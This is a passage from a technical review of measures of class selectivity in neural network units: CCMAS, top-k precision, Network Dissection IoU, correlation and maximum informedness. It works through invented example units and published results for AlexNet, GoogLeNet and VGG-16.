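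In Unit 1, class A scores 1 and the other nine classes score −1, so all ten tie at 1 in absolute value. In real units with such ties, Martin's procedure arbitrarily picked the first class on the list. This largely explains why CCMAS classed 80% of the units as OFF. Including OFF selectivity also raised the average CCMAS from 0.77 to 0.87, while the other averages rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. Even the unit with a minimal gap of 0.93 for one iris species was classed as OFF for a different species.

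Martin recommends using CCMAS only for ON selectivity. That avoids the false OFF units but also misses real ones, such as the clothing unit, which is a perfect OFF unit but has an ordinary CCMAS of only 0.07.

### Negative activations

The range from 0 to 1 holds only if the means cannot be negative. This is true of sigmoid and ReLU units, and Morcos and colleagues used ReLUs in every layer except the output. If A has a mean of 0.3 and the rest has a mean of −0.2, the difference is 0.5, the sum is 0.1, and CCMAS is 5. With means of 0.3 and −0.3, the sum is 0 and CCMAS is undefined. With means of 0.2 and −0.3, CCMAS is −5, which makes A look like an OFF class even though its mean is higher.

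This affects many current networks, because they use smoother variants of the ReLU that dip below zero for moderately negative sums. GELU, which the language models BERT and GPT-2 and many image models use, has a minimum of about −0.17. SiLU, also known as Swish, has a minimum of about −0.28. These dips are shallow, but a unit that is inactive for most images can have class means close to zero, where small negative values distort CCMAS the most. For example, means of 0.05 and −0.04 give a CCMAS of 9. In gated layers, such as those in Meta's Llama language models, the network multiplies a SiLU output by a second number that can have either sign, so the product has no lower limit. Leaky ReLU, ELU and tanh units can also have negative activations.

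Shifting the activations upwards brings the score back into range, but the score then depends on the size of the shift. Adding 0.2 to means of 0.3 and −0.2 gives a score of 1, and adding 0.3 gives 0.71. Replacing negative activations with zeros avoids having to choose a shift, but it can turn a dense unit into a sparse one, which inflates the score again.

### Dense, non-negative units

Martin considers CCMAS reliable when most inputs activate the unit. Gale and colleagues tested a filter that meets this condition in GoogLeNet, a third image classifier. The filter was active for every bus image and for 97% of the others. Its mean activation was 26.7 for bus images and 10.9 for the others, which gives a CCMAS of 0.42. Almost none of that score comes from images with zero activation, and the ratio of about 2.4 to 1 fairly describes how the average bus image compares with the average other image.

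If a unit's activations run from 0 to 1, the two means can also guarantee a minimum separation. Suppose the images outside A have a mean of 0.1 and CCMAS is 0.8, so A has a mean of 0.9. Because no activation exceeds 1, at least 80% of the A images must be above 0.5 for their mean to reach 0.9. At most 20% of the other images can be above 0.5, because otherwise their mean would exceed 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives a hit rate of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%.

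If the rest has a mean of 0.01, a mean of only 0.09 for A gives the same score of 0.8. A unit would have these means if it output 1 for 9% of the class and 1% of everything else, and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid unit can have means this low without any activation being exactly zero, so counting zeros is not enough to rule out the inflation. Reporting both means, on a scale where the unit's maximum is 1, would let a reader tell the two cases apart.

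## The share of top activations that come from one class

Top-k precision ignores most of a unit's activations. The analyst ranks the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, keeps the k highest, and works out what share of them belongs to one class:

top-k precision = (number of class A inputs among the k highest) / k.

The analyst repeats this for every class and uses the highest result as the unit's score. This score is the precision from the two-by-two table, with the threshold just below the kth highest activation. It depends only on how the activations rank, so rescaling them or adding a constant doesn't change it.

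### From human labels to class labels

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used the measure to study two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, and the other had learned the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection that AlexNet uses. For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and cut each one down to the region that drove the activation. They estimated the region's size by covering small patches of the image, one at a time, at about 5,000 positions and recording how much the activation changed.

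Paid online workers then looked at the 60 cut-down images, named a common theme and marked any images that did not fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of the 60 images that fitted the theme. Workers could choose any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines", so a unit could have high precision without being selective for any class.

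Zhou and colleagues used a precision of 0.75 mainly as a filter, leaving out units at or below it when they charted the kinds of theme found in each layer. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. Later papers credit this study with the rule that a unit is an "object detector" if its precision is above 0.75, but many of the units that passed responded to colours or textures, so passing could not by itself make a unit an object detector. Martin also points out that Zhou and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 0.75.

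Zhou and colleagues based their claim about object detectors on more than the top 60 images. They also tested units from the last convolutional stage on photographs with every object labeled, using scores that count missed objects as well as false alarms, and report that many units did very well. They found six lamp units, each of which responded to a particular type of lamp. Such a unit will miss most lamps even if it responds reliably to its own type.

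Gale and colleagues automated the measure by replacing the workers with ImageNet's class labels. They took the 60 images that activated each unit most and calculated the share that came from the most common class. An earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), used the top 100. Automation makes it practical to score thousands of units, but it misses themes that have no class label, such as "blue", which the workers could identify.

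### Scoring the example units

Several of the example units have ties, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among images with the same activation. Choosing at random favors no class. If r places remain and t images are tied for them, of which t_A belong to class A, then a random choice gives class A an average of r × t_A / t places. The analyst can use this average instead of making a random draw.

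| Unit | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 200 | k = 100, active images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At k = 10, Unit 1's single active image ranks first. The other nine are drawn from the 999 images at zero, 99 of which belong to A. On average, 0.9 of those nine belong to A, so counting the active image, A's expected share is 0.19. Gale and colleagues include the same invented unit in their 2019 paper and report a share of 11% at k = 100, which matches the table.

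In Unit 3, 190 images tie at the top and 100 of them belong to A, so the score is 100/190 for any k up to 190. In Unit 5, 200 images tie at the top, half from A and half from B, so each class scores 0.5. Unit 4 scores 1 at k = 10 and k = 100 because all the A images activate it slightly more than the other images do.

### The choice of k

A small k excludes the images of the class that don't strongly activate the unit. Unit 2 scores 1.0 at k = 10, although it responds to 90 of the 100 A images exactly as it does to images of other classes. At k = 100, a mix of A images and images of other classes fills the other 90 places, and the score falls to 0.18.

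The top k images can contain at most k members of a class, so the hit rate at that threshold cannot exceed k divided by the class size. The average class in the AlexNet data has about 720 correctly classified images, so even a perfect top-60 score covers only about 8% of them. The Monarch butterfly unit can therefore have a precision of 95% at k = 100 while most Monarch images fall below the threshold.

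A fixed k also becomes less demanding as the dataset grows. Suppose an investigator tests Unit 2 on ten times as many images, and the same proportion of each class activates it. Now 100 A images have an activation of 1 instead of ten, so the score at k = 100 rises from 0.18 to 1.0. The unit is no more selective, but k is now equal to a tenth of the images in the class instead of all of them.

If k is larger than the class, the score cannot reach 1. At k = 200, at least 100 of the top images must come from outside A, so no unit can score above 0.5. Units 3, 4 and 5 all score 0.5, although only Unit 4 separates the class. Martin notes the same problem with the iris data, which has 50 flowers of each species. With k = 60, the highest possible score is 50/60, or 0.83.

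Setting k equal to the class size avoids both problems. The number of images above the threshold, H + F, is then the same as the number in the class, H + M, so false alarms and misses are equal and precision equals the hit rate. If the score is s and the base rate is b, the false-alarm rate is

false-alarm rate = (1 − s) × b / (1 − b).

With ten equal classes, a score of 0.75 therefore means a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. A high score at this k meets both parts of the standard for class selectivity, but a high score at k = 60 usually does not.

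Even at this k, the score depends on the base rate, as precision always does. Doubling the number of images in each of the other nine classes would lower Unit 3's score from 0.53 to 100/280, or 0.36.

Studies have used very different values of k. According to Martin, the original study used the top 60 images, Rafegas and colleagues used the top 100, and Leavitt and Morcos used the top 1,000. Martin set k to the class size, as Leavitt and Morcos had suggested in an appendix. A precision of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives k and the class sizes.

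### Inactive images and ties

Martin set k to the class size unless a unit was active for fewer images than the class contains, in which case k was the number of active images. This stops images with zero activation from entering the top k by chance, but it again inflates the scores of sparse units. Unit 1 has one active image, which belongs to A, so its score rises from 0.11 to 1.0. A real unit in Martin's work, active for only one handwritten digit, also scores 1.0.

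The exception depends on activations being exactly zero. Unit 2 has none that are, so its score stays at 0.18. Subtracting 0.1 from all its activations would not change the ranking, but it would leave only ten images active and raise the score to 1.0.

Many of Martin's units probably fell under this exception. About a fifth of them were at zero for over 90% of the inputs. With ten classes of similar size, such a unit is active for fewer images than an average class contains. Average precision was 0.74 in the single-layer sigmoid networks and 0.99 in the single-layer ReLU networks, though part of that gap may be a real difference in selectivity.

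The exception also weakens the 0.75 criterion. Among the units trained on handwritten digits, 1,403 of 3,529 (40%) scored above 0.75, as did 590 of 1,824 (32%) of those trained on clothing. Each of these units would have had a hit rate above 75% without the exception, but because of it, some may respond to only a handful of images, and we can't tell how many from the totals.

A simple alternative keeps k fixed and counts only the active images of class A as hits. Unit 1 would then score 0.01 at k = 100, the same as its hit rate. Martin accepts that a version that gives sparse units low scores, like the one in Leavitt and Morcos's appendix, might have been a better guide to class selectivity.

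Ties can also occur at the top of the range. Martin's sigmoid unit that was inactive for only one type of clothing had an activation of exactly 1 for 6,820 images, far more than any class contained. Martin had not planned for this, and the program took the tied images in dataset order. This had little effect on the score, which was 0.14. The largest class had 942 images, so its expected share if the tied images had been chosen at random was at most 942/6,820, or 0.14.

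The same procedure would greatly overstate selectivity on a dataset sorted by class, as many image collections are. If A came first in the file, Unit 5 would score 1.0 for A at k = 100 instead of 0.5. With a fixed k, even a dead unit would score 1.0 for whichever class came first, because all its activations are tied at zero.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human workers in a different way. They used Broden, the collection of about 1,200 labelled visual concepts mentioned earlier. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the researchers could check where in an image a convolutional filter is active as well as which images activate it. The method has five steps:

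1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's full activation map for each one.
2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, counting every position in every map.
3. Enlarge each map to match the concept labels and mark every pixel where the activation reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the filter's mask.
4. For each concept, compare the filter's masks with the pixels that carry the concept's label. Divide the number of pixels in both by the number in either, adding up over the whole dataset before dividing. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
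5. Call the filter a detector if its highest IoU is above 0.04, and name it after that concept.

If the two-by-two table counts pixels instead of images, the score is

IoU = H / (H + F + M).

Network Dissection sets its threshold from a filter's highest activations, regardless of how common the concept is, but its score also depends on pixels below the threshold. Those that show the concept lower the IoU by making the denominator larger. If the pixels above the threshold covered exactly one of 100 equally sized buses, the filter's precision would be 1 but its IoU would be 0.01. Martin describes the method as precision-based because it uses a unit's strongest activations and disregards everything below the threshold, which is accurate for how the threshold is set but not for the score.

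In terms of precision p and hit rate h,

1 / IoU = 1/p + 1/h − 1,

so the IoU can never exceed either of them. This protects it against the inflation that affects top-k precision, but the cut-off of 0.04 is very low. A filter can reach it with a precision and a hit rate of just under 8% each. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the order in which the networks ranked, so 0.04 is better suited to comparing networks than to certifying a single filter.

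The 0.5% threshold also limits the score, much as k does. If a concept fills 20% of the pixels, a mask covering 0.5% of them has an IoU of at most 0.025, even if every marked pixel is correct. A very common concept, such as sky or wall, could therefore fail the cut-off no matter how well the filter tracks it. The exact limit varies because the calculation leaves out images that have no labels of the relevant kind.

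Bau and colleagues tested the method by showing people 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active regions highlighted, and asking whether the label described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by humans. These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable. The test also used only highly activating regions, so it could not measure how often a filter missed its concept.

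The other test replaced the 256 filters of that layer with random mixtures of them, which together carried the same information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If almost any pattern of activity could reach 0.04, the mixtures should have detected about as many concepts as the original filters. The cut-off therefore picks out something particular to individual filters, even though it accepts weak matches.

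### The bus filters

Gale and colleagues tested whether filters that had reached the 0.04 IoU cut-off for "bus" were also selective for images of buses. They used 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. They chose buses because ImageNet has three bus classes: school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. The filters and their IoU scores came from an extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), and Gale and colleagues did not recalculate the IoU. They focused mainly on the filter with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks.

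| Network and training images | Highest IoU for "bus" | Buses in the top 100 images | Share of all 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 0 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 9% |
| VGG-16, scenes (two filters tie) | 0.15 | 45 and 53 | 15% and 18% |

None of these filters, nor any other bus filter in the three networks, comes near the 0.75 criterion. Of the 49 bus filters that Gale and colleagues list, the best has 58 buses in its top 100 images. But a random 100 images would contain only 0.3 buses on average, so a filter with 27 in its top 100 has about 90 times as many as expected by chance. Even the filter with no buses in its top 100 had a mean activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for everything else. These filters tend to be more active for buses, but many other images activate them just as strongly.

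The two scores agree better in some networks than in others. Among the seven VGG-16 filters, those with a higher IoU generally have more buses in their top 100. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the filter with the highest IoU has no buses in its top 100, while the one with 58 buses has an IoU of only 0.08. About a third of that network's 25 bus filters have none.

Defenders of Network Dissection could reply that a pixel-level concept is not an image class. The IoU measures whether a filter's active region falls on a bus, but an ImageNet label names only one object per photograph. A photograph labelled "traffic light" may have a bus in the background, and a filter that correctly responds to the bus would count as a false alarm. ImageNet's photographs also differ from Broden's, so a filter might respond to buses in street scenes but respond more strongly to something rare in Broden and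 common in ImageNet. Bau and colleagues say they measure how well units match human concepts, not how much the network's activity helps to tell inputs apart.

This reply is valid for the IoU, since a low share of buses in the top 100 ImageNet photographs does not make the overlap on Broden wrong. However, unlabelled buses are unlikely to account for all 100 of a filter's top images. Gale and colleagues also looked at the four example images shown for each filter on the project's website, which presumably come from Broden. For 20 of the 49 bus filters, none of the four images showed a bus.

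The name "detector" adds to the confusion. Bau and colleagues describe the IoU as "the accuracy of unit k in detecting concept c", which a reader could easily take to mean that the filter's activity indicates whether a bus is present. An IoU of 0.15 does not support that reading even on Broden, because only 15% of the pixels that are in the filter's mask or labelled "bus" are both.

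## The correlation between a unit and a class

A correlation uses all of a unit's activations, whereas top-k precision uses only the highest, and it needs no threshold. Label correlation compares the activations with the class labels, which are 1 for images in the target class and 0 for all others. Output correlation compares them with the network's own output for the class, such as the probability it assigns to "bus". The two can differ widely for the same unit because networks misclassify some images.

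Both normally use Pearson's coefficient. If image i has activation xᵢ and label or output yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the means, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if images with above-average activations also tend to have above-average labels or outputs.

### Correlation with the label

With labels of 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to

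r = √(b(1 − b)) × (mean of A − mean of the rest) / (standard deviation of all activations),

where b is the base rate. The difference between the means also appears in CCMAS, which divides it by the sum of the means. Dividing by the standard deviation instead means that adding a constant to every activation has no effect and that negative activations cause no trouble. It also distinguishes the two invented units whose matching class means gave them the same CCMAS. With ten equal classes, the one that separates the class perfectly has a label correlation of 1.0, and the other has 0.35.

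A unit that is selectively low for a class has a negative correlation with that class. Martin's sigmoid unit that was inactive for only one type of clothing has a correlation of exactly −1 with that type. An analyst who keeps only the highest correlation across classes will miss such a unit.

Label correlation can also understate selectivity, because any spread in activation within the class lowers it. Suppose half of the A images have an activation of 1, the other half 0.2, and all other images 0. A threshold of 0.1 separates the class perfectly, but with ten classes of equal size the correlation is only 0.82.

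### The two-by-two form

If a unit has only two activation levels, the four counts in the two-by-two table determine its correlation. With the higher level counted as above the threshold,

r = (HC − FM) / √[(H + M)(F + C)(H + F)(M + C)].

Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, shows that this is the geometric mean of two simpler measures. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Markedness is precision plus negative predictive value minus 1, where the negative predictive value, C / (M + C), is the share of images at or below the threshold that are outside the class. In terms of the counts,

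informedness = (HC − FM) / [(H + M)(F + C)],

markedness = (HC − FM) / [(H + F)(M + C)].

The squared correlation between the unit and the class is r² = informedness × markedness. Informedness is the slope of the regression line for predicting the unit's level from the class, and markedness is the slope for predicting the class from the unit's level.

All five example units have two levels, so the identity holds exactly for them.

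| Unit | Informedness | Markedness | Label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Unit 1 has the highest CCMAS of the five units but the lowest correlation. Its markedness is high because the only image that activates it belongs to A, but its informedness is almost zero.

The identity also limits how far a high score can mislead. When r is positive, r² cannot exceed informedness or markedness, because neither can be greater than 1. Informedness is at most the hit rate and markedness is at most the precision, so a two-level unit with a correlation of 0.9 must have a hit rate and a precision of at least 81%. This guarantee does not necessarily hold for units with graded activations.

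Responding to many classes inflates correlation much less than it inflates CCMAS. The unit that responds equally to 50 of 1,000 classes has a CCMAS of 0.91, but its label correlation with each of those 50 classes is only 0.14.

Like precision, markedness depends on the base rate, so correlation does too. If Unit 3 kept its hit rate of 1 and its false-alarm rate of 0.1 in a dataset of a thousand equal classes, its correlation would fall from 0.69 to 0.09, the same score Unit 1 has in the ten-class data. Correlations from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

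### Responding to part of a class

Suppose a two-level unit is active for a share h of the target class and for nothing else. Its informedness is h and its markedness is (1 − b)/(1 − hb), so

r = √[h(1 − b) / (1 − hb)].

For a rare class, b is close to 0 and the correlation is close to the square root of h. A unit active for a quarter of the class scores about 0.5, and one active for half of it scores about 0.71. A reader who takes a score of 0.5 to mean that the unit is active for half the class overestimates that fraction by a factor of two. Squaring the score corrects this if there are no false alarms.

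Gale and colleagues do not report a correlation for the AlexNet unit fc6.1199, but their counts are enough to calculate one for a simplified version that is on for the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly and off for the rest. The simplified unit's correlation with the Monarch butterfly label would be 0.22, even though it would be off for 95% of the butterfly images.

A simulation supports the square-root rule. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took artificial units that matched a concept perfectly and deleted half of the concept's labels at random. Correlation treats activations and labels symmetrically, so this has the same effect as switching a unit off for half of its class. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, the correlation fell from 1 to about 0.71, or by 0.147 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

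False alarms have a similar effect. A unit that is active for every image in two classes out of a thousand also has a correlation of 0.71 with each class, so the correlation alone cannot distinguish it from a unit that is active for half of the images in one class. Informedness and markedness can, because informedness is about 1 for the two-class unit and 0.5 for the other, while markedness is about 0.5 and 1 respectively.

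The choice of images can make the inflation much worse. Oikarinen and colleagues note that some studies of language models save effort by computing the correlation on a sample with half its inputs taken from the most strongly activating ones and half chosen at random. For Unit 2, such a sample might contain the ten A images with an activation of 1, one other A image and nine images from other classes. The correlation in that sample is 0.90, compared with 0.30 in the full data, because the sample leaves out 89 of the 90 A images that the unit misses.

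### A perfect score with a tiny gap

A label correlation of 1 means that the unit has one activation level for the whole class and a single lower level for everything else, however close the two levels are. Unit 4, with levels of 0.51 and 0.50, scores 1, and so would a unit with levels of 1 and 0.

Unit 4's correlation does not overstate its selectivity, because selectivity requires no minimum gap, but a reader could mistake the score for a sign of a strong response. The correlation reflects the difference between the class means relative to the spread of the activations. Adding random variations of about 0.01 to Unit 4's activations would sharply lower its correlation, but would barely affect the correlation of a unit with levels of 1 and 0.

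### Correlation with the network's output

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, call output correlation "class correlation". They correlate a unit's activation with the network's predicted probability for a class over the same images, and take the highest value across classes as the unit's score. They wanted to know whether these scores predict which classes lose accuracy when they switch a unit off.

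Martin describes the measure as the correlation between a unit and an output unit, which doesn't specify whether the output is a probability. Each output unit first computes a raw sum with no upper limit, and the classifier then normally converts the sums from all output units into probabilities that add up to 1. The original definition uses the probabilities.

If a network gave the correct class a probability of 1 for every image, its outputs would match the labels and the two correlations would be identical. Real networks are often much less accurate. An AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues tested, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, classified only 50.6% of its test images correctly. A unit that was active whenever this network predicted "bedroom" would have a high output correlation even if many of the images showed something else. The output correlation is therefore useful for studying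 how a unit relates to the network's predictions, but it does not measure class selectivity. Discarding misclassified images would bring the two correlations closer, though they could still differ where the network was right but unsure.

When the correlation is computed with outputs, one extreme image can also dominate the score. Suppose the activation and the output are uncorrelated across 999 images, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding one image with a value of 50 for both raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.71. Sparse units are especially prone to this, because a few images account for most of the variation in their activations. If a network gave class A a probability of 0.9 for Unit 1's single active image and 0.01 for each of the other 999, Unit 1's output correlation would be 1.0, compared with a label correlation of 0.09.

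The danger is greatest with raw sums. A label offers some protection, because every image in the class has the same value of 1. If a unit is at 1 for all 100 A images and at 0 for the rest, raising its activation for one A image to 50 lowers the label correlation from 1 to 0.28, and raising it further lowers the correlation towards Unit 1's 0.09. Probabilities also offer some protection, because they cannot exceed 1 and a network that recognises a class will usually assign a high probability to many of its images.

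Similar classes cause a further problem, because their outputs tend to rise together. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that responds to beds, which helps the network to recognise both bedrooms and youth hostels. A network may divide the probability between these two classes for a photograph of a bed, and give both almost none for a photograph of a beach. The two outputs are then positively correlated over the whole dataset, and a bed unit may score highly for both. The labels for the two classes cannot rise together in this way, because each image has only one label.

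Suppose the network gives classes A and B a probability of 0.5 each for every image in either class, and 0 for all other images. Unit 5, which is active for both classes, then has a correlation of 1.0 with each class's output and 0.67 with each class's label. A unit that is active only for A has a correlation of 0.67 with B's output, even though its correlation with B's label is −0.11.

### Ranks instead of activations

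Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. This removes the influence of extreme values, because the highest activation out of 1,000 gets a rank of 1,000 no matter how far it is above the next. In the example with one image at 50 on both scales, the rank correlation is about 0.003 instead of 0.71.

Rank correlation works poorly when many activations are tied at zero. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) points out that ties make the attainable range narrower than −1 to 1, so a score is hard to interpret without its bounds. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives explicit bounds for counts. If a unit is at zero for a share z of the images, the output has no ties, and tied images share their average rank, the highest possible rank correlation is about √(1 − z³). This limit is about 0.66 for fc6.1199,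 which is at zero for 83% of the images, and 0.17 for a unit at zero for 99%.

Ties in the labels have a similar effect. If a unit perfectly separates one of ten equally sized classes and all its activations are different, its rank correlation with the label is only 0.52. If a unit separates the class just as well but its activations for the other nine classes are all zero, the correlation is almost 1, because those activations are tied too.

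Programs that give tied images different ranks can produce a spurious correlation. If a program breaks ties by file order, a dead unit gets the ranks 1 to 1,000 in that order. The label ranks also follow file order within each group, the 900 images outside A and the 100 in A. If the A images are spread evenly through the file, the dead unit's rank correlation with the label is about 0.82.

Something like this may have affected the simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues, in which rank correlation barely changed after they deleted half of a rare concept's labels. They attribute the small change to the many inputs with neither activation nor concept. But their artificial units had only two levels, and for two-level data Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients are identical if tied inputs share their average rank. The two coefficients gave different results, which suggests that the program ranked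 tied inputs separately.

An analyst can instead keep Pearson's coefficient and recompute it without the few images that activate the unit most. In the invented data where one image has an activation of 50, removing that image brings the correlation from 0.71 back to 0.

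## Hit rate minus false-alarm rate at the best threshold

Label correlation combines informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, with markedness. Maximum informedness drops markedness. It is the largest informedness that a unit reaches for any class at any threshold:

maximum informedness = max (hit rate − false-alarm rate), over all classes and thresholds.

### Sweeping the threshold

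A program can find this value in one pass through the images.

1. Sort the images from the highest activation to the lowest, and start with a threshold above all of them.
2. Lower the threshold past the next image, or past the next group of images with equal activations.
3. Add the new images to the hit counts of their classes.
4. For each of those classes, compute H/n − (k − H)/(N − n), where H is the class's hits so far, n its size, k the number of images above the threshold and N the total number of images.
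5. Keep the largest value found, along with its class and threshold.

Step 4 can skip every class that gained no hits, because lowering the threshold has only added to that class's false alarms. For the 721,536 AlexNet images and 1,000 classes, this reduces the number of calculations per unit from about 720 million to at most 721,536.

The program must add images with equal activations at the same time, since no threshold can separate them. Adding them one at a time in file order could inflate the score, as it can for top-k precision.

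The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the order of the activations, so rescaling them or adding a constant doesn't change it. It also works with negative activations. To score OFF units, Martin counts the images below the threshold instead of those above it.

### From medical tests to neural units

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, trace the formula to Charles Peirce in 1884 and W. J. Youden in 1950. Youden used it to summarise the performance of diagnostic tests, and medical researchers still use it, under the name "Youden's J", to choose the cut-off for a test.

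Powers derived the same quantity from betting and interprets it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess. If a gambler knows the right answer with probability p and otherwise guesses "A" with probability g, the hit rate is p + (1 − p)g and the false-alarm rate is (1 − p)g. The difference is p for any g. Unit 3 behaves like a gambler who knows the answer for 90% of the images and guesses "A" for the rest.

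Martin proposed maximum informedness as a selectivity score because it is high only when the hit rate and the specificity are both high. Martin considered it the most reliable of the four scores in the thesis. Gale and colleagues adopted it for AlexNet, arguing that it reflects the trade-off between missed images and false alarms.

Their formula is the standard one, but their wording describes markedness. Markedness is the share of images above the threshold that belong to the class, minus the share of images below the threshold that belong to the class. An analyst who programmed the description instead of the formula would give Unit 1 a score of 0.90 instead of 0.01.

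### The largest gap between two distributions

For a single class, maximum informedness is also a standard statistical measure of how far apart two sets of numbers are. Let F_A(t) be the share of class A's activations that are at or below t, and F_R(t) the same share for the rest. With the threshold at t, the hit rate is 1 − F_A(t) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − F_R(t), so

hit rate − false-alarm rate = F_R(t) − F_A(t).

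The largest value of the right-hand side over all t is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions. The more common two-sided distance ignores the sign of the difference, so it equals the higher of the class's ON and OFF scores.

This distance measures the gap between the two distributions at one threshold, and very different units can get the same score. A unit that is active for half of the images in class A and no others scores 0.5, as does a unit that is active for all of class A and half of everything else. With ten classes of equal size, however, every image that activates the first unit belongs to A, compared with only 18% of those that activate the second.

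### Sparse units

Each example unit has two activation levels, so the best threshold lies between them.

| Unit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The main argument for maximum informedness is how it scores Units 1 and 2. Unit 1 has a CCMAS of 1.0, and its top-k precision is also 1.0 if only active images count. Unit 2 has a precision of 1.0 at k = 10. Their maximum informedness scores are 0.01 and 0.10, the shares of class A that strongly activate them, whether the activations for inactive images are exactly zero or 0.1.

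This protection also applies to units with graded activations. Because a false-alarm rate cannot be negative and a hit rate cannot exceed 1, a unit that scores s has a hit rate of at least s and a false-alarm rate of at most 1 − s at the chosen threshold. A unit whose activation is zero for most of a class therefore cannot score highly for that class.

Martin's results are consistent with this. The ReLU unit that was active for only one handwritten digit had an informedness of 0.0009, but scored 1.0 on both CCMAS and precision. In the single-layer networks, average informedness was 0.77 for sigmoid units and 0.82 for ReLU units. The other two scores rose far more, CCMAS from 0.64 to 0.91 and precision from 0.74 to 0.99, which suggests that sparseness accounts for much of their rise.

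### Rare classes

A lower base rate reduces a unit's precision but not its informedness. Suppose Unit 3 keeps its hit rate of 1 and its false-alarm rate of 0.1 in a dataset of 1,000 classes with 100 images each. All 100 images of class A still activate the unit, but so do 9,990 of the 99,900 other images.

| Unit 3 | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 90 | 9,990 |
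| Maximum informedness | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Label correlation | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Someone who saw the unit active in the larger dataset would be wrong 99% of the time in concluding that the image belonged to A. Chicco and colleagues give a formula that accounts for the difference between the last row and informedness. If b is the base rate and q is the share of all images above the threshold, then

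label correlation = informedness × √[b(1 − b) / (q(1 − q))].

In the larger dataset, b is 0.001 and q is about 0.1, so the square root is about 0.1. Chicco and colleagues computed both measures for about 8 million two-by-two tables and found that informedness could reach 0.9 when the correlation was 0.2.

When a class makes up only a small fraction b of the images, a unit can have an informedness very close to 1 and still have low precision. If every image in the class is above the threshold, informedness must exceed (1 − 2b)/(1 − b) for most of the images above the threshold to belong to the class. This minimum is 0.89 with ten equal classes and 0.999 with a thousand. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold were false alarms for AlexNet's highest-scoring unit, but its informedness of 0.91 implies at most about 98%.

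Choosing the threshold with the highest informedness can worsen the overstatement. Suppose that, in the larger dataset, half of the A images have an activation of 1. The other half have an activation of 0.5, as do 9,990 images from other classes, and all remaining images have an activation of 0. A threshold of 0.7 gives a hit rate of 50% and a precision of 100%, for an informedness of 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 gives a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 1%, for an informedness of 0.9. The measure therefore uses the threshold of 0.3, although the unit reliably indicates the class at 0.7.

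Informedness implicitly weights a miss much more heavily than a false alarm when the class is rare. The threshold that maximizes informedness also minimizes the total weighted error if a miss counts (1 − b)/b times as much as a false alarm, where b is the fraction of examples in the class. This ratio is 9 with ten equal classes and 999 with a thousand. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects to using the index for medical tests because the implied weights change with how common the disease is and may not match what the decision-maker cares about.

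### Several related classes

Unit 5 is active for every image in classes A and B and for no others. Class B makes up one ninth of the images outside A, so the false-alarm rate for A is 0.11 and the score is 0.89. The score for B is the same. Reporting only the score for A would leave out class B, which contains half the images that activate the unit.

More generally, if there are K equal classes and a unit responds equally to m of them, its informedness for each is

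(K − m) / (K − 1).

The unit that responds to 50 classes out of 1,000 scores 0.95 for each of them, higher than its CCMAS of 0.91 and far above its label correlation of 0.14. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include about 120 breeds of dog. A unit that was active for every dog and nothing else would score about 0.88 for each breed, although fewer than 1% of the images that activated it would show that breed.

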